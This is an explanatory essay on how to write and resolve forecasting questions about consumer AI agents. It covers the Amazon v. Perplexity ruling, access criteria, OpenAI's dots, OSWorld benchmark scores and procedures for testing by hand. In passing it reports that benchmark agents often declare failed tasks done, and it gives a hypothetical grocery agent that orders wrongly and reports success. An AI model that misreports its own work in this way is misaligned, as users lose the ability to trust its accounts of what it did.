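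On March 9, 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction to bar Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's shop while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered users' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* About a week later, two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the order during the appeal.

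A panel of the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on August 4. According to Rijo, Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. wrote in the opinion that the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool. Accessing a computer means entering it, and the user does this with the Assistant's help in carrying out specific acts. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that state's definition of access may be broader.

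The panel relied on how Comet works and credited the clearest description to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant analyses what the browser displays and consults Perplexity's servers, which never contact Amazon's directly. The panel held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers. It didn't decide whether the Assistant is more like Safari or a human shopper, and found that neither side's precedents closely matched the case.

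The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, so it sent the lawsuit back to the district court. Retail Insight Network notes that the ruling is limited to the facts before the court and sets no general rule for AI agents. Amazon can still set terms of service for its site.

The finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's would not carry over to dots, because a dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers and sends requests to a shop from there. A court might still treat the user as the one who accesses the account, because the dot would also be the user's tool.

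This case doesn't resolve questions about control. Its answer that "the user accesses the account" concerns legal responsibility, and it can be true even when software performs every click. The panel also observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it depends on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. That is consistent with the AI Agent Index's rating of Comet at L4 to L5, because the index counts the model on those servers as part of the agent, so its instructions are not outside help. Nearly every consumer agent takes a goal from a user and runs its model in a data centre, so the panel's description wouldn't distinguish an autonomous product from any other.

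The case matters more for choosing the test site. Some shops ban agents, and Pogorelec reports that others may block them by accident or reject their orders as suspected fraud. A question that can resolve YES only through a purchase on Amazon could therefore resolve NO because of Amazon's policy, however capable the agents are. It is safer to name in advance several large shops that the agent's maker doesn't own, and to accept a purchase from any of them that admits agents on the day of the test.

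## Deciding what counts as accessible to consumers

A shop may accept AI agents even though most of its customers can't get one. An agent can cost $200 a month, work in only one country, or exist only as an API for developers. Manifold's 2024 question covered all such obstacles with the phrase "without significant challenge, need of luck, or retooling". "Retooling" rules out an API that needs a scaffold, and "luck" presumably covers waiting lists and invitations. "Significant challenge" is vaguer. One judge could apply it only to a difficult installation and another to a high price as well, so they might date the same product's arrival months apart.

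### Eight things to check

Access is easier to judge as a set of separate facts, most of which a judge can look up.

| Part of access | What to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Whether people can use it without writing software | An API gives developers a model's output but no finished agent |
| Price | What the cheapest plan with the agent costs | OpenAI's dots needed a plan costing at least $100 a month at launch |
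| Waiting list | Whether everyone who pays gets it, and how soon | In November 2026, only selected subscribers to a cheaper plan had dots |
| Country | Where the company offers it, and to what ages | Dots launched for adults only, and not in the UK |
| Device | Which computers or phones it needs | At first, users had to create a dot on a desktop computer |
| Stage | Whether the company calls it a preview, a beta or a finished product | OpenAI launched Operator as a "research preview" |
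| Set-up | How long it takes and what a person must know | Anthropic's computer-use demonstration required a Docker container |
| Maker | Who offers it | OpenClaw is an open-source project |

A plan's price can mislead because plans also limit use. According to its release notes, OpenAI launched dots without counting their work toward subscribers' usage allowances for a month, and promised to announce terms later. A $20 plan that lets an agent work for ten minutes a day would meet a price limit but give the buyer little use of the agent. Testers should therefore compare what a consumer pays to have the test job done, including any extra credits.

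Set-up is the only part that a judge has to observe. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes tapping the Dots tab in ChatGPT's phone app and setting up a dot with no further input. The dot then began sending her unsolicited observations. This is close to the check that the 2024 question's creator had in mind, in which a person starts the product and sees that it acts alone. Ortiz had been sceptical of agents, which makes her praise more persuasive, but she reports on AI for a living, so watching a few people who have never used an agent would be better evidence about ordinary consumers.

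### Three written rules

Manifold's *Will a frontier AI lab release a computer-use agent product by April?* had a deadline of April 1, 2025 and was more specific than the 2024 question. It required a consumer product that could click buttons on the user's computer, in a browser or on a remote machine. An API alone was not enough, and the creator ruled out Anthropic's developer preview by name. Traders bet on each of five companies separately, and shortly before Operator came out, they gave Microsoft a 64% chance and OpenAI 49%.

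Staufer and colleagues included an agent in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of products, only if it was publicly accessible and worked off the shelf, "with minimal configuration and no software engineering expertise". They call these practicality criteria. They also required agents to be able to do general-purpose work, but that concerns what an agent is for, not who can get it.

| Part of access | 2024 Manifold question | April 2025 Manifold question | AI Agent Index |
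|---|---|---|---|
| Form | No "retooling" | A consumer product, not just an API | Ready to use, not a development framework |
| Price | No limit | Some payment plans are enough | No limit |
| Waiting list | No "need of luck" | Open to all users on an eligible plan | No limited pre-releases |
| Country | Not mentioned | Some regions are enough | Not mentioned |
| Device | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
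| Stage | "Released" | Not in beta | No limited pre-releases |
| Set-up | No "significant challenge" | Not mentioned | Minimal, with no software engineering |
| Maker | An established tech firm; no open-source demos | A frontier AI lab, using its own product | Anyone, if the agent or its developer is prominent enough |

None of the three rules has a price limit, so an agent that cost $5,000 a month could pass all of them. The availability clause in the April 2025 question refers to "all ChatGPT users", although four of the question's five companies don't make ChatGPT, so a judge would have had to work out the equivalent for Google or xAI.

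The rules also require different evidence. The creator of the 2024 question wanted to try the product. Staufer and colleagues used blog posts, documents and demos to decide whether an agent was publicly available. Their method is quicker and anyone can repeat it, but companies often announce a product before every customer has access to it.

### Operator and the word "beta"

OpenAI released Operator almost ten weeks before the April 2025 deadline. It could click, scroll and type in its own browser, and *Introducing Operator* (2025) described it as a "research preview" for Pro users in the United States. Whether it qualified depended on one sentence in the criteria, which required the product to be generally available and "not in beta". The same sentence required that every ChatGPT user have access, though limiting it to certain regions and paid plans was acceptable.

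If the words after the dash explain what "generally available" means, Operator passed, because its limits were a payment plan (Pro) and a region (the United States). A commenter on the market took this view after the launch and called OpenAI the first to release such a product. If "not in beta" is a separate condition, Operator probably failed, since a research preview is essentially an early release. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) also distinguished a research preview from a final product.

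The creator could have settled this in advance. The question cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI planned to release a research preview of Operator in January, but didn't specify whether a research preview would count. Traders who noticed the omission were betting partly on OpenAI's engineering and partly on how the creator would interpret "research preview."

The YES reading is somewhat stronger, because the creator defined general availability by who could get the product. Still, a trader betting NO could have quoted "not in beta" against any YES. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode" on July 17, 2025, so a judge who required something more finished than a preview would have dated its arrival nearly six months later than one who accepted the preview.

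A definition is safer without labels such as "beta" or "preview", because a company can keep the word "beta" on a product that millions of people use, or drop it from one that barely works. To exclude products that only chosen testers can use, the definition can require that anyone who pays gets access. To exclude unreliable previews, it can include a performance test.

### Dots, from September to December 2026

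OpenAI's dots went from a limited launch to wide availability in about nine weeks, so the rules can be compared by date. On September 29, OpenAI began gradually rolling them out to adult subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost at least $100 a month, and to customers on one of its business plans. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland had to wait.

In November, OpenAI tested dots with selected subscribers to Plus, its $20 plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dent (2026) reported the test on November 20 in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*. On December 2, OpenAI made dots available on Plus worldwide and opened them to the European markets it had left out.

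The table applies each rule's access conditions to dots, ignoring the original deadlines.

| Date in 2026 | Who could get a dot | 2024 question | April 2025 question | AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | The first Pro subscribers in the rollout | Yes, if the tester was one of them | Not yet | Yes |
| When the Pro rollout finished | Every adult on Pro outside the EEA, the UK and Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
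| November 20 | Also some Plus subscribers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| December 2 | Adults on Plus or Pro worldwide | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Index's criteria give the earliest clear YES. Dots were on sale to the public on September 29, and a judge could rely on OpenAI's announcements without waiting for an account. The 2024 question could also have resolved YES that day, but only if its creator subscribed to Pro and was early in the rollout, which is the kind of luck the rule was supposed to exclude. The April 2025 question required access for all users on some plan in some region, so its date was the end of the Pro rollout. A gradual rollout has no obvious last day, so a question that depends on that day should state how to determine it, perhaps by asking the company's support staff or checking several unrelated accounts.

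On December 2, the cheapest way to get a dot fell from $1,200 to $240 a year, and individual subscriptions in France included one for the first time. Most consumers would probably choose that date as the day dots became accessible, but it makes no difference to any of the rules. A rule would need a price limit and a list of countries to detect this change.

"Consumer" could mean someone who pays nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but those on the Free and Go plans still could not create a dot on December 2. Keverenge points out that Meta's rival assistant, Muse, was already free in the markets where Meta offered it. A question about free agents could therefore have resolved YES without dots.

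The delay also shows that a forecast of consumer access has to account for factors such as computing power and regulatory approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help OpenAI and users learn how people used them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a month before the wider release, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, said such a release would take a breakthrough in computing efficiency. OpenAI then started to send different tasks to different models, some much cheaper to run. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. Ortiz reports that Europe had to wait for regulatory approvals.

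These are mostly OpenAI's own explanations, and competition from a free product gave it another reason to lower the price. But if cost was the main obstacle, a forecast that the $20 release would soon follow September's working product depended on the price of computing. The change of models also affects the test. The dots that Pro subscribers tried at launch ran on GPT-6 Astra, while a Plus subscriber's dot in December might do the same task with a cheaper model. A judge should use the plan named in the question, because a more expensive plan may give better results.

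Payments became available on a separate schedule. Steele reports that ChatGPT Wallet opened in November only to Pro subscribers in the United States with a US-issued Visa, Mastercard or American Express card. Plus subscribers there got it on December 2. A Plus subscriber in the Netherlands could therefore create a dot that day but couldn't pay through Wallet. If a question combines an access test with a control test that requires a purchase, the same person on the same plan in the same country must be able to pass both. Otherwise a judge might combine European access with American payments and count a product as accessible to consumers when nobody in Europe can use all of it.

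### OpenClaw and the exclusion of open-source agents

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that did not begin as a company's product. It uses large language models to carry out tasks, keeps running on a schedule, and takes instructions through messaging apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, according to the description of Manifold's *Will one of the big labs (Anthropic, OAI, Google, or XAI) release*, a question about whether a large lab would release a similar agent before May 2026. An AI wrote that description, so its details may be wrong. Staufer and colleagues confirm that OpenClaw drew a great deal of attention and concern in 2026.

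The 2024 question would probably have excluded OpenClaw, however easy it was to use, because it was an open-source project. Excluding open-source projects was a reasonable proxy for consumer access in 2023, because most consumers would not have bothered to install AutoGPT.

As a measure of access, though, the exclusion can be wrong in both directions. Anthropic is an established lab, but its computer-use demonstration was too hard for most consumers to set up. Volunteers could package an agent like OpenClaw so that a person only had to double-click an installer and enter a card number to pay for the model. It would be about as accessible as many commercial programs but still fail the 2024 rule. A small company could also run the software on its own servers and sell access through a website. Consumers would have a finished product, but not from a frontier lab or an established firm.

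The exclusion limits the question to corporate releases. That is a good subject for a forecast, and the title of the 2024 question was about an established tech firm. A large company can put an agent in an app that people already have on their phones, whereas OpenClaw's users have to seek it out. A large company's customers also know whom to complain to when the agent buys the wrong thing. But a NO under such a rule doesn't mean that consumers lack autonomous AI, since they may have got it from someone other than a large company.

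Staufer and colleagues handle this better by judging prominence and ease of use separately. An open-source agent with at least 20,000 GitHub stars can meet their condition on public interest, but it must also work without software engineering expertise. Stars, which come largely from programmers, therefore cannot make up for a difficult installation.

The question about OpenClaw-style agents is explicitly about corporate release. It excludes betas and research previews but accepts a product that is "clearly marketed as a production-ready agent product", so a company could get a beta accepted by advertising it as production-ready. The description also mentions Claude Dispatch, which Anthropic launched in March 2026 and which works only while the user's computer is awake with the Claude app open. Someone whose only computer is a laptop would lose their "persistent" agent when they closed the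 lid. The user's device can therefore affect the result of the extended-work test as well as access to the agent.

An author who cares about consumers and not about companies could write:

> An agent counts as accessible to consumers if, on the day of the test, any adult in the United States can get it without an invitation for no more than $30 a month, including the use the test job requires. A person who does not program must also be able to set it up within 30 minutes on a common computer or phone, using only the instructions that come with it. The agent may come from any maker, who may call it a preview or a beta.

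The numbers are examples, but the question should set specific numbers before trading starts. Operator fails because it costs $200 a month. Dots pass on December 2, 2026 if the $20 allowance covers the job. Muse meets the price limit, and OpenClaw's result depends on whether people who don't program can install it in time. Ten such people would be enough for a rough trial, and OpenClaw would pass if eight of them succeeded. To ask about corporate release instead, the question's author can replace the last sentence with a list of companies.

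### Availability is not use

An agent can be cheap and easy to get while hardly anyone uses it. Companies' announcements blur the distinction between availability and use because they tend to give the largest number. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on October 21, 2026, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts since the August launch. That is roughly one person in 40 in the two countries.

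The figure is good evidence of access, because ten million people could hardly have set up accounts if doing so required special skill or luck. It is much weaker evidence of use, because a person who opened Muse once in August counts as much as one who relies on it every day. Meta reported an average of 3.64 billion daily active users for Facebook, Instagram and its other established apps. A comparable figure for Muse would be the number of people who gave it a task in a given week or, better, the number for whom it finished one.

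The State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* makes a forecast about use. For it to come true, a major retailer must report that agents completed more than 5% of its online sales (agentic checkout), and spending on advertising aimed at AI agents must reach $5 billion. As of July 2026, no retailer had met the first condition.

Suppose a retailer sells $40 billion of goods online in a year, with an average order of $50. To reach 5%, agents would have to complete 40 million orders worth $2 billion. If all 10 million Muse account holders shopped there, each would need to place four orders a year through an agent. A product could therefore pass every access test above while agent orders stay far below the 5% needed for this forecast to resolve YES.

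A looser definition would have changed the answer. Salesforce, a business software company, attributed $262 billion of the $1.29 trillion in online sales worldwide during the 2025 holidays to the influence of AI and agents. That is about 20%, four times the threshold, but it includes gifts that people bought themselves after asking a chatbot for ideas. State of AI Report excludes such sales and warns that retailers have an incentive to blur the distinction between them and purchases made by agents.

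Retailers may also be unable to count agents' purchases accurately. An agent that works through the customer's browser can look like the customer to the retailer, which was one of Amazon's complaints about Comet. No major retailer had published the share of its sales that agents completed. A NO could therefore mean that few people shop through agents, that retailers cannot detect them, or that no retailer chose to report the number. The advertising condition is even harder to judge because no public tracker covers that spending. Asking a random sample of adults whether an agent completed a purchase for them in the past month would measure use more directly, although some would misremember or confuse advice with a purchase.

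A product can also become unavailable after launch. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the United States buy from Etsy sellers inside the chat, with more than a million Shopify merchants to follow. OpenAI withdrew it after about five months, then returned to payments with Wallet in November 2026. Because of the withdrawal, two similar questions would have resolved differently. "Will OpenAI release a way to buy things inside ChatGPT by June 30, 2026?" would have resolved YES because of the September launch, while "Will consumers be able to use Instant Checkout on June 30, 2026?" would have resolved NO. An author asking about release can still require the product to stay available for a minimum period, such as 90 days, so that a brief trial doesn't settle the question.

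## Deciding how well the agent must work

An agent can plan, work alone and operate its user's accounts, and still do its job badly. Manifold's 2024 question required only that an autonomous system exist, not that it succeed. Question writers who care about success have to add a threshold, and the "mostly work" question showed that a threshold without a number is hard to judge.

### Existence or success

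An existence test suits the question of when agents first gain a capability, because one well-documented run can settle it without anyone having to defend a particular success rate. It also suits a safety review, because an agent can cause harm, such as sending the rent to the wrong account, long before it becomes reliable.

Almost any agent can pass a test that requires only one success. If an agent books the right hotel once in fifty tries, its maker can publish a video of that run, even though the agent will fail most customers. A minimum success rate is closer to what people want to know when they ask whether they can have an autonomous assistant.

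The two tests can give opposite results for the same systems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A question about whether AI could attempt such work would have resolved YES, while one about whether it could replace the person doing it would have resolved NO. But the NO depends on how demanding Epoch is as an employer, and any threshold has a similar limitation.

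*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published on April 3, 2025, predicted separately whether agents would exist and how reliable they would be. It forecast that mid-2025 would bring "stumbling agents", personal assistants that could order food online or add up a budget spreadsheet but were unreliable in practice. A later forecasting question used this prediction as one of three milestones for 2025. The other two were subscriptions of more than $100 a month for the best agents and the construction of much larger data centres. The question required at least two of the milestones to be met, and it resolved YES with an explanation that counted all three.

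That result tested only half of the forecast about agents. The milestone required either that assistants capable of multi-step tasks be on sale or that companies be using coding and research agents. It didn't require any of them to fail, so flawless assistants would have produced the same YES. OpenAI's Operator, the main evidence, was also weak support because it had been released in January, more than two months before the scenario came out. Testing the other half would have required measuring how often the agents failed.

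### Fifty steps at 98%

Small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For 50 steps at 98% each:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that gets 98% of steps right fails almost two in three 50-step jobs. To finish 90% of them, it would need to get 99.8% of steps right, or make about one mistake in 475 steps.

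The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If the agent notices and fixes half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing rises from 36% to about 61%. If it fixes nine in ten, the chance rises to 90%. An agent can therefore gain as much from checking its own work as from making fewer mistakes.

### One success in five, or five in five

Repeating a job has a similar effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding in all of five independent attempts. It will almost certainly succeed at least once, since the chance of five failures is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

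| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | At least four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | 19% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 53% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 92% | 59% |
| 98% | Almost 100% | 99.6% | 90% |

A test that requires only one success in five attempts is barely stricter than an existence test, because an agent that usually fails will probably pass.

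The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds matters to a consumer only when failures do little harm and are easy to spot. Someone who wants a birthday invitation can ask for five designs and throw four away. Someone whose agent orders the groceries every week gets one attempt, and any mistake is delivered. If each order has a 90% chance of being right, about five orders a year will be wrong. The chance of getting all four orders right in a month is only 66%, so the user has to keep checking the basket. For most jobs that involve money or an account, the single-attempt success rate shows how many mistakes to expect, and the chance of an unbroken run of successes shows whether the user can stop checking.

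It also matters whether the agent reports its failures. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading values on the screen, and they usually reported the work as done. A grocery agent that orders forty litres of milk and reports success causes its user much more trouble than one that reports it couldn't find any, which takes only a minute of the user's time.

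### What OSWorld measures

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known source of success rates for computer use. It contains 369 tasks that people do on ordinary computers, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The agent gets an instruction in plain English and a virtual machine, a simulated computer running the Ubuntu operating system. The files and programs the agent needs may already be open. It looks at the screen, controls the pointer and keyboard, and continues until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

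A script then inspects the state of the machine. If the task was to clear Amazon's cookies from the browser, the script checks the browser's cookie data to confirm they are gone. Each task has its own check, and the agent may reach the required state through any sequence of actions.

Most of the tasks are short, with a median of six actions. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark gives the example of filling an image's background layer with green, which takes six. One of the longest tasks takes 104 and involves marking multiple-choice exams and recording the scores. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by recognising that they can't be done.

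People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original study, with a median time of two minutes, while the best model completed 12%. The human figure is a baseline that an agent could exceed, because the testers were college students, some of whom didn't know the software, and some of the tasks were ambiguous or broken.

Checking only the final state has a drawback for consumers, because an agent can do damage on the way to the right result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) grades more than 2,800 subgoals within such tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

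### The best scores of late 2026

Agents have passed the human baseline on the short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for a corrected edition of OSWorld, ranked Intelligence-Indeed Agent first in August with 90.2%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%. The benchmark may have little left to measure, because Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks it reviewed.

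XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, and its collaborators responded with a much harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

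Each task has about 27 checkpoints, so an agent can earn partial credit without finishing. In June 2026, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks in full but earned 54.8% in partial credit. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

The number of steps in each task helps explain the drop. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. If every call had to be right, an agent that got 99.5% of them right would still complete only about a fifth of the tasks. The agents also spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

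Scores rose quickly over the following months. The table combines the Yutori figures with results from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Steel.dev and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Benchmark | Agent or model | Tasks completed in full | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Not reported |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Not reported |
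| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, with modified tasks and grading | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not reported | 89.3% |

The 89.3% in the last row is the share of checkpoints passed, not the share of jobs finished. An agent that fills in an expense claim perfectly but forgets to submit it may score 96% by passing 26 of 27 checkpoints, yet its user doesn't get the money. A consumer threshold should count completed jobs rather than checkpoints.

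Test conditions also change the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but 79.5% on version 2.1 in Anthropic's comparison. On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the company's own Navigator n2 scores 45.5% with a limit of 150 steps and 65.2% with a limit of 500. A question with a 60% threshold could therefore resolve either way for the same model unless its author specifies the benchmark version and step limit.

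### Rules for a numerical criterion

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* shows how many rules it takes to define a single score. Traders bet on ranges of scores, and the creator had anticipated several ways to dispute the result.

| Possible problem | Rule in the question |
|---|---|
| A developer makes many attempts and lets the grader pick the best | Such scores don't count |
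| An agent uses a fortune in computing power | Computing may cost no more than a person's wages for the same work |
| A model has seen the tasks in training | The resolver adjusts or disqualifies the score |
| A score falls exactly between two ranges | The higher range wins |
| Sources report different scores | AI Digest, which ran a forecasting survey with the same question, decides |
| The grader marks correct work as wrong | None |
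| The benchmark changes before the deadline | None |

The ban on multiple attempts was meant to be fair to the human testers, who apparently had one try and couldn't see the grader. It didn't settle whether agents could explore several options internally. One trader defended a system that considered ten branches per task, arguing that it submitted a single result and never learned which branches were correct. That is a sensible reading, but for a consumer it also matters whether the exploration has effects. For example, an agent may compare ten flights before it buys one, but it must not buy ten and keep the best.

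The wage rule is harder to meet if the cost includes failed attempts. At $30 an hour, the rule allows $1 of computing for a two-minute OSWorld task and $48 for a 1.6-hour task from OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev lists an agent called Simular Sai at $15.70 per task, well under the $48 limit. But Sai fully completes only 28.25% of tasks, so each completed task costs about $56. An author should specify whether failed attempts count towards the cost.

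The missing rule on grader faults soon mattered. A commenter noted that an updated Operator had scored 42.9%, but that OpenAI blamed problems with the automatic grader and believed the true figure was much higher. Automatic graders do sometimes mark successful runs as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. At that rate, correcting the errors would add about three points to a score of 80%.

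Graders can also pass work that should fail. Epoch AI found a task in which the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, and the script accepts any reduction, even one that makes the cells unreadable. If developers may appeal only their failures, scores can only go up. A fair rule would either require an independent reviewer to check a random sample of both passes and failures, or use the official score, errors included.

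XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) then announced a corrected edition of the benchmark on July 28. By one commenter's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about 27% on the original to about 36% on the new edition, while OpenAI's agent fell from 36% to about 31%. Eli Lifland, who was handling the resolution, at first planned to estimate a score for the original benchmark or cancel the question. By January, at least one trader had concluded that results from the new edition counted.

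On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast of 11 people in the June before the question resolved was 72.3%. The question resolved to the range from 70% to 80%, based on AI Digest's figure of 72.5%. The close match was partly luck, since the forecasters put half of their probability outside the range from 63% to 82%.

The result also somewhat supports the untested half of *AI 2027*'s forecast, because the best system at the end of 2025 still failed more than a quarter of these short tasks. But people had failed about as many in the original study, and the system was a leaderboard entry rather than a consumer product.

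### When every answer must be right

A single-attempt score doesn't show whether an agent will do the same job correctly next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked a model each question six times and used the results to estimate the model's chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

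The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

One slip has a large effect on this measure. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 1/3

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The family then scores at most one third, even if the model never misses the other three questions.

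Even so, the models did better than independent errors would predict. At 97% accuracy per answer, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 61%. The models beat that because each tends to miss the same few questions repeatedly and get the rest right every time. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly. Consumers can tolerate these failures more easily because they learn which jobs to do themselves. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and those failures are harder to plan around.

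*Humanity's First Exam* tests question answering, not agent work. The models had no tools, took no actions and couldn't check their answers against anything outside the prompt. The researchers also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the scores don't represent everyday requests. The 85.8% can't be compared with the human accuracy of 90.8%, because each person answered a question only once. The results are still relevant to agents that work from screenshots, since 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, much like the misread values in Artificial Analysis's office tasks.

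### A threshold for consumer agents

The right percentage depends on the job, just as METR's time horizons depend on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%. A holiday planner that succeeds 80% of the time may be worth having if the user reads the plan before paying. The same rate would be intolerable for paying bills. For a general question about consumer agents, a criterion could read:

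> The agent makes one attempt at each of 20 different jobs, within time and cost limits set in advance. It must complete at least 16. A job is complete only if the result meets every requirement in the user's request and the agent caused no harmful side effects. The agent may wrongly report success on at most one job.

If the jobs are about equally hard, an agent with a 90% success rate has a 96% chance of completing 16 or more, and one with a 70% rate has a 24% chance. The agent must also stay within the limit on false reports. It will pass if it fails four jobs and reports all four failures, but not if it fails two and reports both as done.

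## Testing a product by hand and settling disputes

Somebody has to run the jobs to find out whether a product meets a threshold such as 16 out of 20. On Manifold, that is usually the person who wrote the question, using their own account and computer. The jobs they choose and how much they help the agent can change the answer.

### The check, step by step

1. Fix the date, account, country and plan. Companies change their agents often, and two subscribers may not get the same features. The tester should also note the device, the permission settings and any usage limit on the account.
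2. Choose the task before seeing the product. A tester who has watched an agent work may pick something it does well without meaning to. The author can write ten tasks before trading starts, leave them with someone else, and have that person draw one on the day.
3. Set limits on set-up time and help. The author should state when set-up ends, which instructions the tester may read, and whether the tester may write code.
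4. Record what the agent did and where the user stepped in. A screen recording with a visible clock is enough.
5. Publish the record with the verdict. It should include failed attempts and leave out passwords and account numbers.

Suppose the job is to return a lamp to an online shop and put the courier's pick-up time in the user's calendar. The tester may help only by signing in and approving the return.

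| Minute | What the agent did | What the user did | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reached the shop's login page | Signed in | Yes |
| 4 | Found the order and asked whether to submit the return | Approved it | Yes |
| 6 | Asked which calendar to use | Answered "home" | No |
| 7 | Entered the pick-up for Tuesday, though the shop's page showed Thursday, and reported success | Nothing | |

The agent fails because it needed an extra answer and because the date is wrong. A tester who checked only that the shop had accepted the return would have missed the wrong date. A reader who thinks the question about calendars was reasonable can ignore minute 6 of the record and still see that the agent failed, because the date is wrong.

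### The market that an agent had to resolve

Manifold's *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024) proposed a hands-on test. A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the windows, buttons and menus people use to operate software. In about January 2024, the question's creator observed that agents were bad at clicking and reading screenshots, but expected them to learn to navigate any GUI about as well as a person. On January 1, 2025, the creator would put on a blindfold and use only voice commands to direct an agent to resolve the question itself as YES. If this took more than 30 minutes, the answer would be NO.

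The blindfold kept the creator from reading the screen for the agent, and a success would have needed no further proof. But the agent also had to take spoken commands, which is unrelated to operating a GUI.

The creator later added several rules. The agent could be free or paid, open source or proprietary, and could run anywhere. It had to open a browser and log in to Manifold on its own. Another Manifold user could demonstrate the agent under the same restrictions, in case the creator couldn't get access. After testing one agent, the creator thought a YES was "somewhat likely".

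By the end of 2024, the creator of a Manifold question still knew of no agent that combined a voice interface with computer use. Around January 1, 2025, the creator tried to resolve the question with Claude's computer-use demo, which had no voice interface. The demo kept hitting rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use an API in a given period, and crashed because it couldn't recover from the errors. The creator then announced that the question would resolve NO in two days unless somebody suggested a voice-driven agent that needed no custom code.

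Traders suggested several systems, including a version of the Claude demo with a voice interface from Hume AI. The market's creator couldn't get one to work and excluded another under a "frankly ad-hoc" reading of the criteria, which ruled out modifying an AI just for this market. The creator wrote that four or five hours of work might have produced a system that passed, but "it wouldn't prove anything".

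The question resolved NO on January 4. The creator disliked the result because somebody could probably have attached a voice interface to Claude's demo and improved it until it passed. Traders who had read the question that way could ask for a refund. The creator also regretted emphasizing voice, "which I didn't expect would become the main bottleneck".

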